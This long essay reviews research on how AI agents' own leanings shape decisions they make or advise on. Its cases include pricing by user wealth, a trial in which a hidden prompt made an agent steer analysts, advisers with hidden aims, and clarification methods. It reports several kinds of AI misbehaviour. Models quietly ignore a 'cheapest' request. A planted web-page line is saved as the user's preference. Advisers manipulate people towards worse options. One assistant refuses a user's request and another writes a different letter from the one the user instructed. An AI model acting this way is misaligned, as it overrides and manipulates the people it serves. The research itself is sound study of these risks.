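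Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where they gave usable results. For five of the models, the table shows how much more the options recommended to rich users cost on average than those recommended to poor users.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | $177 | $217 |
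| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | $13 | $56 |

Most of the difference came from higher prices for the rich. Compared with the flights the models recommended when they knew nothing about Alex, rich users' flights cost $85 more and poor users' flights cost $51 less. Insurance cost $172 more for rich users and $14 less for poor users.

The models were clearly responding to information about money. When the researchers blocked the financial part of the profile, the flight gaps fell to between −$11 and $17. Blocking the employment part left most gaps as large as before or larger. The models could also infer Alex's wealth from email. In one message, headed "Your Annual Tax Filing", the rich Alex had $847,000 in capital gains and the poor Alex had a wage of $31,400. When Claude Opus 4.8 had no profile and could open only two emails, the flight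 gap was $248. It was $59 when the model could open all ten, perhaps because the other messages made the evidence of wealth less prominent.

This doesn't yet show that the models acted against anyone's wishes. The figures in the table average over four versions of the request, and in three of them a gap could result from good service. "Find me a flight" leaves price open, and a rich traveller may well want to pay for a better seat. "Most comfortable" leaves room for judgement, because people can disagree about whether a wider seat is worth a stopover. "Under $200" permits any flight below that price. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a gap doesn't by itself mean anyone is worse off.

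"Find the cheapest" is different because it tells the agent how to rank every flight. Alex should get the same five flights whether he is rich or poor. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came close, with gaps of $21 and $20. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. We don't have to guess what the rich users would have preferred, because they asked for the cheapest flights and the model gave them something else. The gap between the groups shows the fault better than a comparison with the $91 minimum would, because even a perfect list of the five cheapest flights would normally average more than that. The models rarely disclosed that they had weighed price against anything else.

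Priyanshu and colleagues use "adversarial delegation" for any tendency to recommend more expensive options to richer users without being asked, a term that fits Gemini 2.5 Flash much better than Claude Opus 4.8. Claude had the largest overall gap between rich and poor users, but the gap nearly closed once the user asked for the cheapest flight, so its tendency mostly affects choices the user leaves unspecified. Gemini's tendency changed the objective itself. The ranking that best predicts its recommendations is closer to "what this person can afford" than to "cheapest first". The effects might be smaller for real users, since the invented users were either very rich or very poor and sent only one message.

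### Safe bets

When an agent has little information about its user, it tends to choose what most people choose. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of Facebook pages and asked which one a user should follow next. The user already followed both pages, but the model was not told this. Either answer therefore suited the user, and any pattern in the answers came from the model.

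Across 1,000 users, the model's picks were more popular than random picks from the same pairs, which made each user's selection less distinctive. The effect was small (0.21 standard deviations) and shrank to 0.08 when the model also had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. But the picks made with this extra information covered a narrower range of topics than those made without it.

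A second experiment compared agents with 348 people making real choices. Each person picked at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from lists of 150 each. An agent that knew nothing about them chose items that were 2.2 standard deviations more popular than theirs, though its choices were slightly more varied. An agent with a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations chose less popular items than they did, but its choices were less varied on one of two measures. So neither agent reduced both distinctiveness and variety in this experiment, although the paper's subtitle suggests that AI agents reduce both.

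An agent can produce both kinds of loss by guessing well. Suppose 60% of people prefer film A and 40% prefer film B. An agent that knows nothing else will be right most often if it picks A for everybody, and then nobody sees B. The same can happen within one person's choices. Suppose a woman watches a comedy on seven evenings out of ten and a drama on the other three. An agent that doesn't know which evening is which will be right 70% of the time if it always picks a comedy, but only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) if it picks at random in her proportions. A comedy is the best guess each evening, so she never sees another drama. This would explain why Matz and colleagues found larger losses when agents chose items one at a time than when they chose the whole set at once.

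People's own choices hardly changed when ChatGPT only sorted the lists, whether or not it personalized the order. All 150 items were still available. The AI's tendencies had much more effect when it made the selection itself.

Shopping agents also rely heavily on a few obvious signals, as Cherep, Ma and colleagues found in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025). They had 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop, in more than 80,000 trials. A higher customer rating raised a product's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points in 14 of the models, and by 81 points in OpenAI's o4 Mini. When the ratings were equal, most models chose based on price, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. This effect disappeared when the researchers also made the displayed prices equal, so the models had been responding to the price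 itself and not to some other feature of the cheaper products.

The size of a difference mattered surprisingly little, and a small advantage often settled the choice. This looks more like a rule to take the better-rated product, and compare prices only if the ratings are equal, than like weighing quality against price. An agent that follows this rule may pay a lot more for a slightly better rating. The 30 people who faced the same choices were much less sensitive to ratings (5 points) and prices (9 points), though with so few participants neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

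A single sentence about the user could change these priorities. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices and most other considerations stopped mattering. Telling them that the user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of added sales phrases, such as a claim that a product was the review site Wirecutter's top pick. It is good that the models respond to such information, but a woman who says she is watching her budget probably doesn't mean that ratings no longer matter to her.

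### Remarks that outlast their purpose

A remark has wider effects if the assistant stores it. Many assistants keep notes about their users and consult those notes in later conversations, when the user may want something quite different. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions, changing only what the model remembered about the user. Each question had two or three facts that the user needed to know.

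The note "Prefers short, simple answers" made every model leave out such facts more often. The share of answers that omitted at least one rose from 16% to 64% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At least 78% of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own values, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral notes, the models almost always set out the considerations and left the choice to the user. When the notes included the user's request for short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the choice for the user in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, and GPT-6 Luna in 3%.

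The preference can also come from someone other than the user. Cahyono had the models summarise a web page with a line telling AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time. Gemini then made the choice for the user on 80% of the value-laden questions, and DeepSeek did so on 95%. Asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain, Gemini replied "Under an eave or awning" and didn't mention carbon monoxide, although the user's attached garage was in its notes. The planted line did not affect GPT-6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, so this problem is avoidable.

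Answer length explains most of the omissions. Notes about the user made answers 14 points more likely to miss a critical fact, but only 3 points more likely when Cahyono compared answers of the same length. DeepSeek also seems to have left some things out deliberately. When its notes described the user as anxious, well over half of its written reasoning traces included a decision to omit something for the user's sake. It is unknown whether any of this leads people to worse decisions. When another AI model played the user and planned from the answers, it made about as many bad plans in every condition, presumably because it could fill the gaps from its own knowledge.

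### A guess, an artefact or a preference?

A tendency could have at least three explanations. The model may be guessing what the user wants. The tendency may be an artefact of how the options appear on the page, or of an association the model learned in training and applies where it is irrelevant, as the walking model in the first section seems to have done with keys. Or the model may have a stable preference, meaning it ranks outcomes the same way whoever the user is and however the options appear.

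We can't tell which explanation is right by asking whether the tendency came from training, because training can also produce a habit of guessing or a stable preference. But the explanations predict different results when we change the situation.

| Explanation | If we reorder the options | If we change what the model knows about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about the user | Same choice | Choice can change |
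| Artefact of presentation | Choice can change | Same choice |
| Stable preference | Same choice | Same choice |

Suppose the agent keeps booking the woman a 6:10 a.m. flight. To find out why, we could shuffle the search results, and then tell the agent that she hates early mornings. If it books a different flight after the shuffle, the order of the results affected its choice. If it switches to the 7:30 after being told about her mornings, it had probably assumed that she wanted to arrive early. If it does neither, and keeps choosing the earliest flight on other routes, a preference for early flights becomes a serious possibility. An association from training has no row in the table because it could produce any of these patterns, depending on what triggers it.

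The easiest tendencies to identify are those that depend on how the options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that if a model's choice flips when researchers relabel or reorder the options, the model "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form". Many choices fail this test. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models had to pick one of two software tools with equally neutral descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked whichever tool came first in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude did so in 21%. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first option in 56% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when they had little other information to base the choice on.

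Order therefore tends to matter most when the options are otherwise close, as they often are when the objective is underspecified.

Several of the other tendencies look like guesses about what the user wants. The gap between rich and poor users almost vanished when the models couldn't see financial information, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 it shrank to about $20 when the user asked for the cheapest flight. A model that had been guessing would change in this way, because it doesn't need to guess once the user has said what she wants. Adding a sentence about the user changed how much weight the shopping models gave to price and ratings, and GPT-4o favoured popular Facebook pages less when it had more information about the person.

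Gemini 2.5 Flash's $208 gap is harder to explain. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the model took "cheapest" to mean cheap by the standards of someone with that much money, which would be a poor guess about what the user meant. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate rich people with expensive things and applied that association regardless of the request, which would be an artefact of training. Both explanations predict that the gap disappears when the model doesn't know the user's wealth, so the recommended prices don't show which is right. Researchers avoid this uncertainty only when they give a planner its tendency themselves, as in a trial that tested how far people follow it.

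The best evidence for stable preferences comes from financial choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. They presented each pair in both orders so that they could subtract the effect of position. After this correction, the models reliably preferred a portfolio that had both a higher expected return and lower risk than the alternative. They also rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

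Buchanan and Foster then estimated how much each model dislikes risk. They scored a portfolio as V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of risk) and β is the model's aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, ranging from 0.003 to 0.011. These differences could affect the choice between a safer portfolio, with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one, with 10% and 30%. The riskier one adds 5 to μ and 875 to the term in brackets, so a model should choose it only if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.005) would usually choose the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o (0.007) the safer one. A person who asks for "a sensible investment" could end up with a different level of risk depending on which company's model she uses.

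These preferences are only partly stable. When the two portfolios were identical, several models almost always chose by position. That is harmless in itself, but it shows how they choose when options are nearly equal. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the others changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences isn't, and that this instability affects its choices only when it is close to indifferent.

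Even a perfectly consistent aversion to risk might be a guess about what the investor wants. The models were told nothing about the investor, and caution is a reasonable default because most investors dislike risk. Reordering the options can't rule this out. A better test would be to tell the model that the investor welcomes risk and can afford to lose the money, and see whether it remains cautious. Park's business dilemmas come closer to that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never gave up its cautious recommendation under commercial pressure, which is hard to explain as a guess about what the firm wanted. Its caution on questions such as food safety is probably the strongest candidate here for a preference that the model keeps regardless of who is asking.

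A model's preference can be stable even though someone else chose it. Buchanan and Foster retrained an openly available model towards several levels of risk aversion chosen in advance, and its choices then closely matched those targets. A vendor could do the same, and its customers would see a consistent attitude to risk with no obvious sign of where that attitude came from.

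## How far do people adopt the planner's preferences?

When a person makes the final decision, a planner's tendencies shape the team's goal only as far as that person accepts them. *Deference* is the human's adoption of the planner's tendencies, knowingly or not. We can't measure it by counting how often people agree with their agents. If the woman flying to Chicago approves a direct flight, the agent may have persuaded her, or she may always fly direct.

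Researchers can tell these cases apart by setting the agent's preferences themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial that did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. The trial tested what Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

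### Five coin flips

Each analyst worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had joined the service. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and end it otherwise. The board did not say how to measure productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

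The analysts therefore had to make four decisions before they could recommend anything. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each decision and for the final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
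| Farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares the enrolled farms' improvement after joining to the other farms' improvement over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for known differences between them.

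The choice of measure and of which farms to count can easily decide whether the service passes. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 5%. The yield gain is well above the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost has risen by only about 1%. Or suppose the 60% of farms that stayed out would gain nothing from joining. The 6% gain among enrolled farms then averages only 2.4% across the full membership.

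For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The researchers told the agent which side to take in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. In the same prompt, they told it to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

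On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time.

### What the coin flips establish

An analyst who ignored the agent would still match its lean half the time, so 86% overstates the agent's influence. A better measure is how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. That difference was 72 percentage points, which is consistent with the 86% figure because people who follow either lean 86% of the time will choose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when it doesn't. If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin toss determined 72% of these decisions, and analysts would have made the same choice either way in the other 28%.

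KIberblick reports that when the agent was given no side to argue for, it chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. Analysts who agreed with that agent might have done so only because they had learned the same textbook methods as the model. The researchers avoided this problem by using a coin flip to decide which side each analyst's agent argued for. Because the coin flip was unrelated to an analyst's training or taste, the analysts whose agent favoured yield per hectare were, on average, like those whose agent favoured yield per unit of cost. Apart from chance, only the agent's lean can explain why the two groups chose so differently.

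The lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on the recommendations, and this result doesn't show that the analysts made up their own minds at this stage. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, which also misses the 5% standard (p = 0.110).

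The agent also influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier decisions. Among analysts who recommended either rolling out or discontinuing, the agent's four analytical leans, each set by a coin flip, were enough to predict the recommendation to the board 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory and deserves less weight than the registered tests. The researchers registered those tests after 17 participants had started, which is a small weakness of the trial as a whole.

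When analysts had taken a side on an analytical decision before the agent disagreed with them, they switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. Because people also change their minds for other reasons, the researchers compared this with how often analysts abandoned a side that the agent supported. Switching was 53 percentage points more common when the agent disagreed. This result probably rests on few decisions, because in 77% of decisions the agent had stated its view before the analyst took one. Most of the deference in the trial therefore seems to have come from analysts who had no settled view.

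### Whose recommendation was it?

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. No one suspected that the researchers had told the agent which side to take. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

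Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called this classic subliminal manipulation, which seems too strong. The agent made its case openly, in text the analysts read, and nearly half of them did not rate the recommendation as more their own. People asked to justify a choice normally give reasons without saying who first suggested them, so analysts who didn't mention the agent had not necessarily forgotten its part.

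The 52% may have been partly right. The agent's lean on the recommendation itself had only a modest effect, so many of them may have looked at the estimate and drawn their own conclusion. They were more likely to overlook how much the estimate depended on the agent. This is Turner's concern, that an analysis can look sound while resting on judgement calls its author barely considered. The cooperative's board would have the same difficulty. It would read competent reasons for measuring yield per hectare and see no sign that, had the coin landed the other way, it would be reading competent reasons for a different measure.

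### Is it a mistake to follow the agent?

Research on "overreliance" usually studies people who accept wrong advice from a machine. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this approach requires a right answer, and the analytical decisions they studied had none. An analyst who chooses a defensible option after hearing an honest argument for it has done nothing wrong. The analysts in this study knew the methods but were new to farming, which gave them an extra reason to listen to advice.

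The participants didn't look very hard at the alternatives, though. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about other options, and the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might disagree with it. The trial may be a poor guide to how much ordinary agents influence people, because the hidden prompt told this one to argue for one side. An agent that laid out both options might have had less effect.

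The trial may also understate the problem in another way. Coin flips decided which way the agent pushed each analyst, so its influence largely cancelled out across the group. A commercial model has the same defaults for everyone. If analysts working alone would split evenly between two options, and the model's usual preference influenced them as much as the planted one did, 86% of their analyses would use the option it favored. The researchers warn that this could create a false consensus among teams that use the same model, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. A reader who saw 43 of 50 independent teams measure yield per hectare would probably take it as strong evidence that this was the right measure.

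The agent also seems to have improved the work. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (six of the eleven) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The group without AI was small, and its members apparently chose to work that way, so they may have differed from the others in skill or experience. But the gap in quality is wide enough to take seriously. A cooperative might well prefer a competent analysis based on the agent's choices to a flawed one based on its own analyst's choices.

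### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues studied advisers that pushed people towards options that were worse for them. Their experiment appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. The worse options included a subscription that was hard to leave and, for the emotional problems, avoidance or self-blame.

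Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and one had the same aim plus established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 10% of people would otherwise prefer it, multiplying the odds by five raises that to 36%. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial problems and 20 in the emotional ones.

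The influence tactics may have added little, as the adviser's aim seems to have caused most of the harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the financial problems, 5.3% of people with the plain misaligned adviser switched to the best option, compared with 4.4% of those whose adviser also had the tactics. In the emotional problems, the neutral adviser led 28.2% of people to switch to the best option, compared with 11.7% for the plain misaligned adviser.

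The 72-point gap in the trial of analysts is between people whose agents pushed them in opposite directions. If both agents had equal influence, each would have shifted people about 36 points relative to a neutral agent, close to the 38-point shift. So honest arguments for a defensible option and dishonest promotion of a bad one may have moved people by similar amounts, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

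Most participants called the misaligned advisers helpful. For the emotional problems, 86.5% called one misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. Users' ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether an adviser has served their goals. But the participants were rating options in invented scenarios, and might have looked more carefully at an adviser's suggestions if they had been about to spend their own money.

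### When the agent changes the document

In those experiments, the AI tried to influence a choice before the human made it. An agent that carries out a human's choice can also depart from it afterward. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines assistants that rely on past conversations to decide what a user wants, even when the user now asks for something else. In one of the public complaints included in the paper, a user asked for a final image prompt, and the assistant refused, listed the day's earlier "final" attempts and called the request procrastination.

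In an experiment with 360 people, some participants told the AI to cancel, but it wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Of the people who received this letter, 75% sent it. When the AI openly resisted the instruction, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed their instructions.

Open resistance is more annoying, but the user can see the disagreement. A finished letter looks like success and would be counted as one in a record of completed tasks. Yet eleven of the senders still gave cancellation as their final intention, so they had sent a letter requesting a suspension they had not chosen. The others may have read the letter and decided that a suspension was better, or adjusted their stated intention to match what they had just sent.

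### Flattery and convergence

A different worry about AI advice is that chatbots flatter people and so strengthen their existing leanings instead of replacing them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, including investing, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one that the researchers had told to be more agreeable.

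On average, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned one way and those who had leaned the other, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. The extra-agreeable version reduced the gap less, but didn't widen it significantly.

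Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. The results from tasks with a correct answer support this, since the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. This is good evidence against the simple view that talking to an AI worsens people's judgement. It also shows that a chatbot can use agreeable language while moving people away from their initial views.

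A narrower gap between participants doesn't show that they resisted the chatbot's own preferences, because the gap would also narrow if they adopted them. Suppose half the participants lean towards giving a stranger $20 and the other half lean towards $80. If good information moves everyone halfway to $50, they give $35 and $65, and the gap falls from $60 to $30. If the chatbot itself favours $80 and moves everyone halfway there, they give $50 and $80, and the gap is again $30. The average gift is $50 in the first case and $65 in the second, but we can't tell from the gap alone which has happened. To find out, we would need to vary the chatbot's own preference, as in the trial of analysts.

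### What expertise protects against

In the trial of analysts, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI made a reliable difference to how easily people were led, though with only 50 people the trial could have missed a moderate one. A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), found that expertise did matter. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using a coding agent on a task from a software company's hiring process. They had half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm.

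The brief told participants that the data didn't record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute label. If a participant simply passed on the brief, the agent tended to invent a label from certain variables and then predict it from the same variables. For example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as having left, and then predict that people who attend few meetings leave. The reported accuracy of such a model is about 90% or more, but the model has only recovered the rule used to create the label. Of the 15 notebooks that presented a trained model, 11 had this flaw.

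Participants who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and many of them completed less of the task. Participants' self-reports were again a poor guide to their behavior and results. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated, and those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied but did no better work. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as a source of hypotheses, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people and one task.

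If these findings hold up, the two studies need not conflict. An expert can spot the error that makes a circular model worthless, but will find no error when checking the work of an agent that prefers yield per hectare to yield per unit of cost. Knowing statistics helps people judge whether an analysis answers its question properly, but it helps much less in deciding which measure of success a cooperative ought to care about.

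### The goal or only the route

Deferring to the planner affects only how the team reaches an outcome if every option the planner might prefer leads to the same outcome, or to one the human likes just as well. Suppose the woman's agent prefers one travel site to another, and both sell the 7:30 flight at the same price. She can follow that preference for years without changing the team's effective goal. Similarly, if the advisory service had raised productivity by 12% on every measure, an analyst could have followed any of the four analytical leans and still found that the service passed the board's test.

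Adopting the agent's preference changes the outcome when the options have different results, and it changes the team's effective goal when it repeatedly shifts outcomes in the same direction. If a cooperative's analyst reviews ten programmes a year with an agent that always favours yield per unit of cost, the cooperative will keep the programmes that save money and drop those that bring bigger harvests at a higher price. With an agent that favoured yield per hectare, it would tend to do the opposite. The board never chose between cheaper farming and bigger harvests, but knowing the agent's preference would help predict the board's decisions.

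The choice of farms and the choice of weights are both about goals, because they determine whose gains count and how much. The choice between difference-in-differences and levels adjustment is more about means, since both methods can estimate the same effect and better data might show which comes closer. The board would presumably drop a method if it learned that the method gave misleading answers, but no such discovery would give it a reason to stop caring about costs. A preference for a poor method can still do serious damage, because it makes the board less likely to achieve its goal.

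The human's own goal may also change. If the agent has convinced an analyst that costs matter most, she will measure yield per unit of cost next time, even if her next agent argues against it. But if she merely went along, she will follow the next agent's preferences, and a change of model could then change the team's goal without anyone deciding to. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open which happened in their trial. They could learn more by giving the same people a second task and repeating the random assignment.

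## What keeps the team's goal close to the human's?

In the assigned-lean trial, people mostly followed their agents on questions they hadn't settled for themselves. Limits on the agent, such as a fare cap, help a person who already knows what she wants to rule out. If she hasn't thought about the choice, the agent could ask her before it plans, show her afterwards what it decided, or present the options in a way that pushes her less. Its developer could also train it to follow rules about such choices.

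### Asking before planning

If a planner asks the user to break a tie, it can't break the tie with its own leaning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known formal account of why a machine would ask. It describes a game between a human and a robot in which a parameter θ determines how good each outcome is. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value of θ is. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ, and θ. Researchers also call these *assistance games*, as in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020).

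A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking about it. In an assistance game, both the robot and the human do better if the robot learns θ, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot starts each step with a belief about θ, observes what the human does, updates the belief and acts. The human's best action therefore depends on what the robot believes. If the woman flying to Chicago knows that her agent assumes business travellers like early starts, she should tell it that she doesn't.

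Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much it inconveniences her. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that she wants a direct one. On some scale of inconvenience, a wrong choice is a loss of 100 and answering a question is a loss of 10. If the agent books the cheapest flight without asking, her expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If it asks and she answers correctly, her loss is 10. So if she always answers correctly, asking is better whenever the chance of guessing wrong is above 10%. Even if she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, her expected loss from asking is 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, which is still lower than the 40 from guessing.

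The calculation changes when a task involves many choices. Suppose a coding agent has to make 50 choices. It has a 40% chance of getting each of five wrong, and a 2% chance of getting each of the other 45 wrong. The costs are the same as before.

| Policy | Cost of questions | Expected loss from wrong guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| Ask about all fifty | 500 | 0 | 500 |
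| Ask about the five | 50 | 90 | 140 |

The agent should ask about the five uncertain choices. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a similar policy, in which an agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve what it does next. But even under the best policy in the table, the planner makes 45 of the 50 choices by itself.

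Language models don't reliably ask when they should. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models often settle on one reading of a vague request and give a confident wrong answer. Telling them to clarify didn't solve this, because they then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Training seems to work better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asks about 86% of vague instructions. When complete instructions are included, its decision whether to ask is correct about 84% of the time. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about software tasks matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. It did so by favouring questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer.

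An agent also has to notice that a request leaves something out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague queries into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed the gap. An agent in the last group won't ask, even when asking would take little effort. A model that confidently reads "cheapest" as "cheap for someone this rich" won't check what the user meant.

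These results tell us much more about unstated preferences than about preferences the person has yet to form. *LHAW* (2026) removes details from complete instructions, and the tool that answers the agent's questions can see the original version, so there is always a missing fact to recover. Assistance games likewise assume that the human knows θ from the start. This fits a traveller who forgot to mention a preference, but not one who has yet to form it. The way the agent words its question could influence the answer the second traveller makes up.

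### Showing what the agent decided

A person with no prior opinion about a choice may form one when she sees what the agent chose. Researchers at the University of Washington give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds it correct, buys the tickets, and pays a surcharge at the door. She needed to know that residence affected the price, since the agent had made no arithmetical or factual error for her to catch.

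In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) consider it untenable for an agent to interrupt its user about every such decision. They propose that the agent, after it has finished, show the user the paths it didn't take, and they tested this with 48 novice data analysts. For each of two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, the analysts stated what they believed, looked at results labelled as AI-generated, and stated their beliefs again. They saw a single analysis for one question, and three or nine defensible analyses side by side for the other, with the choices that distinguished them.

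The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how far people followed it by dividing the change in their belief by the distance between their initial belief and the displayed result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. Showing the alternatives reduced the weight people put on extreme results by 0.28, a large effect (0.63 in standardized terms). Their final beliefs were also closer to the middle of the range.

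This added 138 seconds of review, worth about $1.90 at the participants' pay of $50 an hour. That is trivial for a decision about a farming programme but a noticeable share of the savings on a cheap flight. Participants also rated the task about two thirds of a point more demanding on a nine-point scale. Nine analyses seemed to help only slightly more than three, and the study was too small to confirm the difference.

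The result probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, because a typical analysis would mislead people less than the most extreme one. But people are unlikely to find the alternatives without help, since only six of the 48 named a specific alternative choice when asked what they would try next. The display also carries a risk that people will choose the analysis closest to what they already believe, as one participant did. Choosing this way is a poor method for finding out whether a service raised crop yields, though it is quite a good one for deciding which flight to take.

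Human experts designed the analyses in this study, but agents can produce alternatives too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents generated 4,392 analyses of one question about immigration and welfare. All of them passed a review of their methods, but their results varied widely. Nobody can read that many analyses, so someone or something has to select a few. If the agent shows its own three favourites, it regains the influence it has when it writes the shortlist. The Washington researchers' short version showed the lowest, middle and highest results, a rule that leaves an agent much less room to favour its own preferences.

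Users can also review decisions while the agent is still working. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, tested a side panel called Sidecar, where a second AI model lists choices the main agent made without instructions and suggests other directions to explore. For example, if a user asks for an app to organise a potluck dinner, Sidecar might point out the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes.

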